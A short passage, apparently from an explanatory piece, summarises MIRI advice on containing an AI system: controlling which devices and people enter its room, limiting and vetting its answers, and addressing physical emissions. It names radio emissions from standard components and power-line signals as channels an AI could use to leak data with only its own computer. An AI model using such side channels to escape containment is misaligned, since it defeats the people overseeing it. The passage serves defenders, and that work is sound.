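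After that, the defender can control which drives, phones and people enter the room, then limit the length of the answers and decide who reads them, and then address physical emissions. MIRI advises a defender who is short of time to start with the channels that can carry data quickly without hidden hardware. It expects the most critical to be radio emissions from standard components and signals on power lines. An AI system could use both with only the computer it runs on.
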